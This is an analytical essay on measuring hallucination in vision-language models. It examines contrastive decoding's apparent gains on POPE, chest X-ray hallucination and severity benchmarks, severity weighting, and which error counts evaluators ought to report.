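A model's balance between misses and false yeses isn't fixed. Anyone who can read its scores for "yes" and "no" can shift the threshold between them, and some methods that claim to reduce hallucination may do little else. The best-studied case is contrastive decoding, which runs a VLM twice for each token. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the second run uses a copy of the image blurred with random noise, and the final score of each token is

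(1 + α) × score with the clear image − α × score with the noisy image

where α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that a model that can barely see will fall back on habits of language, such as mentioning a fork after a knife, so subtracting its scores should remove those habits.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that contrastive decoding raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE by pushing its answers towards "yes", whether or not the object is there. With a noisy image, the model mostly fails to find the object and answers "no", so subtracting the noisy-image scores from the original scores favours "yes". This raises accuracy on COCO images because LLaVA normally says "yes" too rarely on them.

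To test this explanation, they tried two tricks that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are close. They published accuracies and the share of "yes" answers. On a balanced test, these determine both error rates, because the false-yes rate equals the share of "yes" answers minus the accuracy plus 50 points. For the random version with COCO images, this gives:

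| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Miss rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Prompt that asks for "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 22.2% | 2.6% |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 44.2% | 16.2% | 4.6% |

VCD, a method meant to reduce hallucination, raised accuracy by 1.5 points but nearly quadrupled the false-yes rate, the share of absent objects that the model reports as present. The accuracy gain came entirely from fewer misses. POPE also wrongly labels some absent objects as present, which favours a method that makes the model answer "yes" more often.

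VCD's push toward "yes" made results worse where the model already answered "yes" too often. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% and raised the false-yes rate from 23% to 35%.

The prompt is weaker evidence than the forced "yes". Forcing "yes" in close cases beat VCD on all three models in this version of the test, but the prompt beat VCD only on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it gained 3.5 points against 2.5. It gained less than VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.5 points against 1.5) and on Qwen-VL.

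Yin and colleagues also trace part of the reported gains to the baseline. Many papers compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, in which a model that gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% will output "yes" 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods include a plausibility constraint that discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, for example a tenth. If "no" has 91.2%, the cut-off is 9.1%, so "yes" is discarded and the model always outputs "no". The constraint makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and scores higher on POPE than random sampling does.

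They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains over sampling. That fits the results on adversarial GQA questions, where the constraint accounted for 1.2 of the 1.3 points that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained with VCD, but on random GQA questions it accounted for only 1.6 of 2.8.

### A constant in place of the correction

Changes in accuracy can't show whether a method reacts to hallucinations. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by measuring LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin, its score for "yes" minus its score for "no", on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The model had wrongly said "yes" to 257 absent objects and rightly said "yes" to 3,453 present ones. A method that corrected hallucinations would lower the margin in the first group and leave it unchanged in the second.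 VCD, a contrastive decoding method, raised it for 96.5% of the hallucinated answers, by an average of 3.3, and raised it by 3.6 for the correct ones.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with the same constant for every image. Adding 0.84 to every margin gave accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified model and 85.0% to 85.9% for the three contrastive methods tested. The constant has a small unfair advantage because they chose the value that worked best on these questions. But adding a constant equal to VCD's average shift, which involves no such choice, gave 86.5%. The part of VCD's correction that varies from question to question therefore lowered accuracy. The constant doesn't reduce hallucination either, because raising the margins can only produce more yes answers.

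The evidence isn't equally strong for all three methods. Self-introspective decoding (SID), in which the second run is given only the least informative parts of the image, raised the margin by 3.1 for correct answers and 1.6 for hallucinated ones. So its correction contains some information about which answers are hallucinated, though it still moves the margin in the wrong direction for most of those answers. The analysis of margins also covers only one model and one benchmark.

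For free-form answers, Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object (CHAIRs) was:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
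| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding has the lowest rate for every model. On LLaVA, SID is 5.6 points better than random sampling but 1.8 points worse than greedy decoding, so a paper that compared it only with random sampling would report an improvement. With 500 images, the 1.8-point loss could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence of a gain over greedy decoding. On Qwen and InternVL, the constraint alone did better than either full method. Yin and colleagues likewise found that VCD raised LLaVA's CHAIRs from 21.6% with greedy decoding to 25.4%.

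A later study, Shin (2026) in *BTS*, partly supports contrastive decoding. It compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores with those the model produces when the image is removed instead of blurred. On adversarial POPE questions, this raised accuracy from 83.6% with greedy decoding to 84.5%, a small but statistically significant gain, while contrast with a noisy image lowered it to 80.7%. Across three models and three versions of POPE, removing the image never did worse than greedy decoding and did significantly better in four of the nine cases. In captions, however, it significantly raised the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated.

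### Hallucination rates for chest X-rays

In medicine, the model that makes the fewest errors may not be the one whose errors do the least harm. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients. For each X-ray, it asked every model to describe all findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and list possible diagnoses, which produced 15,408 answers.

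A keyword program compared each answer with 12 kinds of finding taken from the radiologist's report. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it invented a finding or left one out, so the rates include omissions. A judge model rated the severity of each error from 1 (no clinical impact) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed finding). The second rate below is the share of answers with at least one error at level 3:

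| Model | Hallucination rate | Rank | Severe rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 1 | 36.4% | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 2 | 74.7% | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 3 | 46.8% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 4 | 43.0% | 2 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 5 | 71.4% | 4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 6 | 80.2% | 6 |

The best and worst models keep their ranks, but LLaVA-NeXT drops from second to fifth. BiomedCLIP, which ranks first, is unusual because it picks findings from a fixed list by their similarity to the image rather than writing text.

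LLaVA-NeXT's severe rate is higher than its overall rate, which would be impossible if both came from the same count. The severe rate came from the keyword program, and the overall rate came from the judge. The program caught only 67.5% to 85.3% of the answers that the judge flagged, depending on the model. Wang and Li explain that it misses subtler errors, such as faulty reasoning.

However, some of those answers may have been clean, because the judge flagged almost everything. On 210 answers that people had also labelled, it flagged 171 of the 172 hallucinated ones and 34 of the 38 clean ones. Wang and Li report this as an F1 of 0.907, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.901. The keyword program's recall against human labels was 94.3%.

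The evidence for the severity ratings is also thin. The judge came within one level of the human rating on 97.1% of the answers compared, but on a three-level scale, a judge that always chose the middle level would do so every time. Two of the severe rates have a further problem. Gemini was the main judge, so it rated the answers of Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 was the second judge, so its severe rate comes from the keyword program and may be too low.

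The yes/no questions produce the sharpest reversal. In 79% of them, the finding was present. Wang and Li also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for five of the models. From that and the hallucination rate, one can work out each model's approximate miss rate and false-yes rate:

| Model | Hallucination rate, yes/no questions | Miss rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
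| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 2% | 93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 0% | 100% |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6% | 29% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 33% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 79% | 11% |

The two models with the lowest hallucination rates answer "yes" to nearly every question about whether a patient has a condition. They are wrong on only 21% of these questions because only 21% of the findings were absent. Qwen2-VL usually answers "no", so it has by far the highest rate even though it invents findings least often of the five models. Without the yes/no questions, it would move from last place to third overall, less than a point ahead of GPT-5.1.

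Wang and Li recognise that some models default to one answer, so they prefer balanced accuracy for yes/no questions. Yet they also recommend these questions as the most cost-effective first defence against hallucination, because the hallucination rate is on average 55 points lower than for open descriptions. LLaVA-NeXT would achieve that improvement by answering "yes" to every question.

### Severity weights and who sets them

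One could combine the levels of severity into a single score by giving each a weight:

weighted rate = Σ w_k × share of answers with an error of level k

Suppose model A makes a minor error in 10% of its answers and a dangerous one in 1%, while model B makes a minor error in 4% and a dangerous one in 2%. Model B has fewer errors in total, 6% against 11%, but model A is safer if a dangerous error counts as more than six minor ones. Adding up severity scores on a scale from 1 to 3 would also favour model B, because a dangerous error would count as only three times as bad as a minor one, which few doctors would accept if the error could kill a patient.

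In radiology, such weights can be based on existing guidelines from the American College of Radiology, which rank findings by how urgently someone has to act on them. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares AI-written radiology reports with reference reports and sorts the differences into four tiers adapted from these guidelines, from critical to routine.

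The same omission can belong to different severity tiers. Leaving "no pulmonary embolism" out of a report is critical if the doctor ordered the scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, but routine if the doctor ordered it for another reason. A fixed weight for each type of error can't capture this difference, so whoever assigns the severity needs to know what the answer is for.

Benchmark builders can badly misjudge the severity of errors. To test their program, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports three times each and insert up to seven errors that were meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each version without knowing which errors the model had inserted. They logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant, meaning they would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Some of the logged errors were probably not among those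 inserted, but a benchmark that relied on the intended severity would still have greatly overstated the danger.

This suggests that the weights should come from people who know what happens after an error. For radiology reports, that means radiologists, though patients may weigh an unnecessary biopsy differently. For photo descriptions, it means blind users. Developers shouldn't set the weights alone, because they could choose ones that favour their own model. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results, and evaluators should publish the number of errors at each level so readers can apply other weights.

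The weights can also decide how to use a set of models. Wang and Li combined their six models by letting them vote on each finding:

| Voting rule | Missed findings | Invented findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what any model mentions | 12% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Give better-calibrated models more votes | 36% | 10% | 0.56 |

The percentages are shares of the present and absent findings, respectively, and about 13.5% of all possible findings were present. The second rule has the best F1 of all those tested, but the first has lower expected harm if missing a finding is more than about six times as harmful as inventing one. A hospital might well decide that this is true of a collapsed lung but not of a harmless scar, so it might use a different rule for each finding.

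### The minimum to report

Tyukavina and colleagues ask mapmakers to publish the confusion matrix together with user's and producer's accuracy and their confidence limits, so that users can calculate whatever other metric they need. For a yes/no hallucination test, this fits into a few lines. Here is an example for the adversarial questions with corrected labels, with Wilson intervals that ignore the grouping of questions by image:

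| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma 2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects: "yes" / "no" | 1,174 / 13 | 1,065 / 122 |
| Absent objects: "yes" / "no" | 317 / 1,180 | 57 / 1,440 |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 1.1% (0.6% to 1.9%) | 10.3% (8.7% to 12.1%) |
| False-yes rate (95% interval) | 21.2% (19.2% to 23.3%) | 3.8% (3.0% to 4.9%) |
| Better of the two at 5% prevalence if | a miss costs over 36 false yeses | a miss costs less than that |

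The last row depends on the intended use, so evaluators should state how common the objects are expected to be, which absent objects people are likely to ask about, and whether a person checks each "yes" before it leads to any action. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a false-yes rate of 21% is dangerous or just inconvenient.

For free-form answers, the equivalent counts are the numbers of answers checked, claims checked, false claims at each severity level, omissions and refusals.

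A study of a method claimed to reduce hallucination also needs to report how many correct answers the method made wrong, as well as how many wrong ones it corrected, as Yin and colleagues recommend. It needs the comparisons that Bendre and colleagues recommend, with greedy decoding and with a control that contains no information about the image, such as random noise of the same size.

This kind of control can also help evaluate whole systems. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 models that write CT scan reports against a fixed template that described a normal scan regardless of the image. Most of the models made more clinically significant errors than the template, because they added more unsupported findings than the number of real findings they reported correctly.
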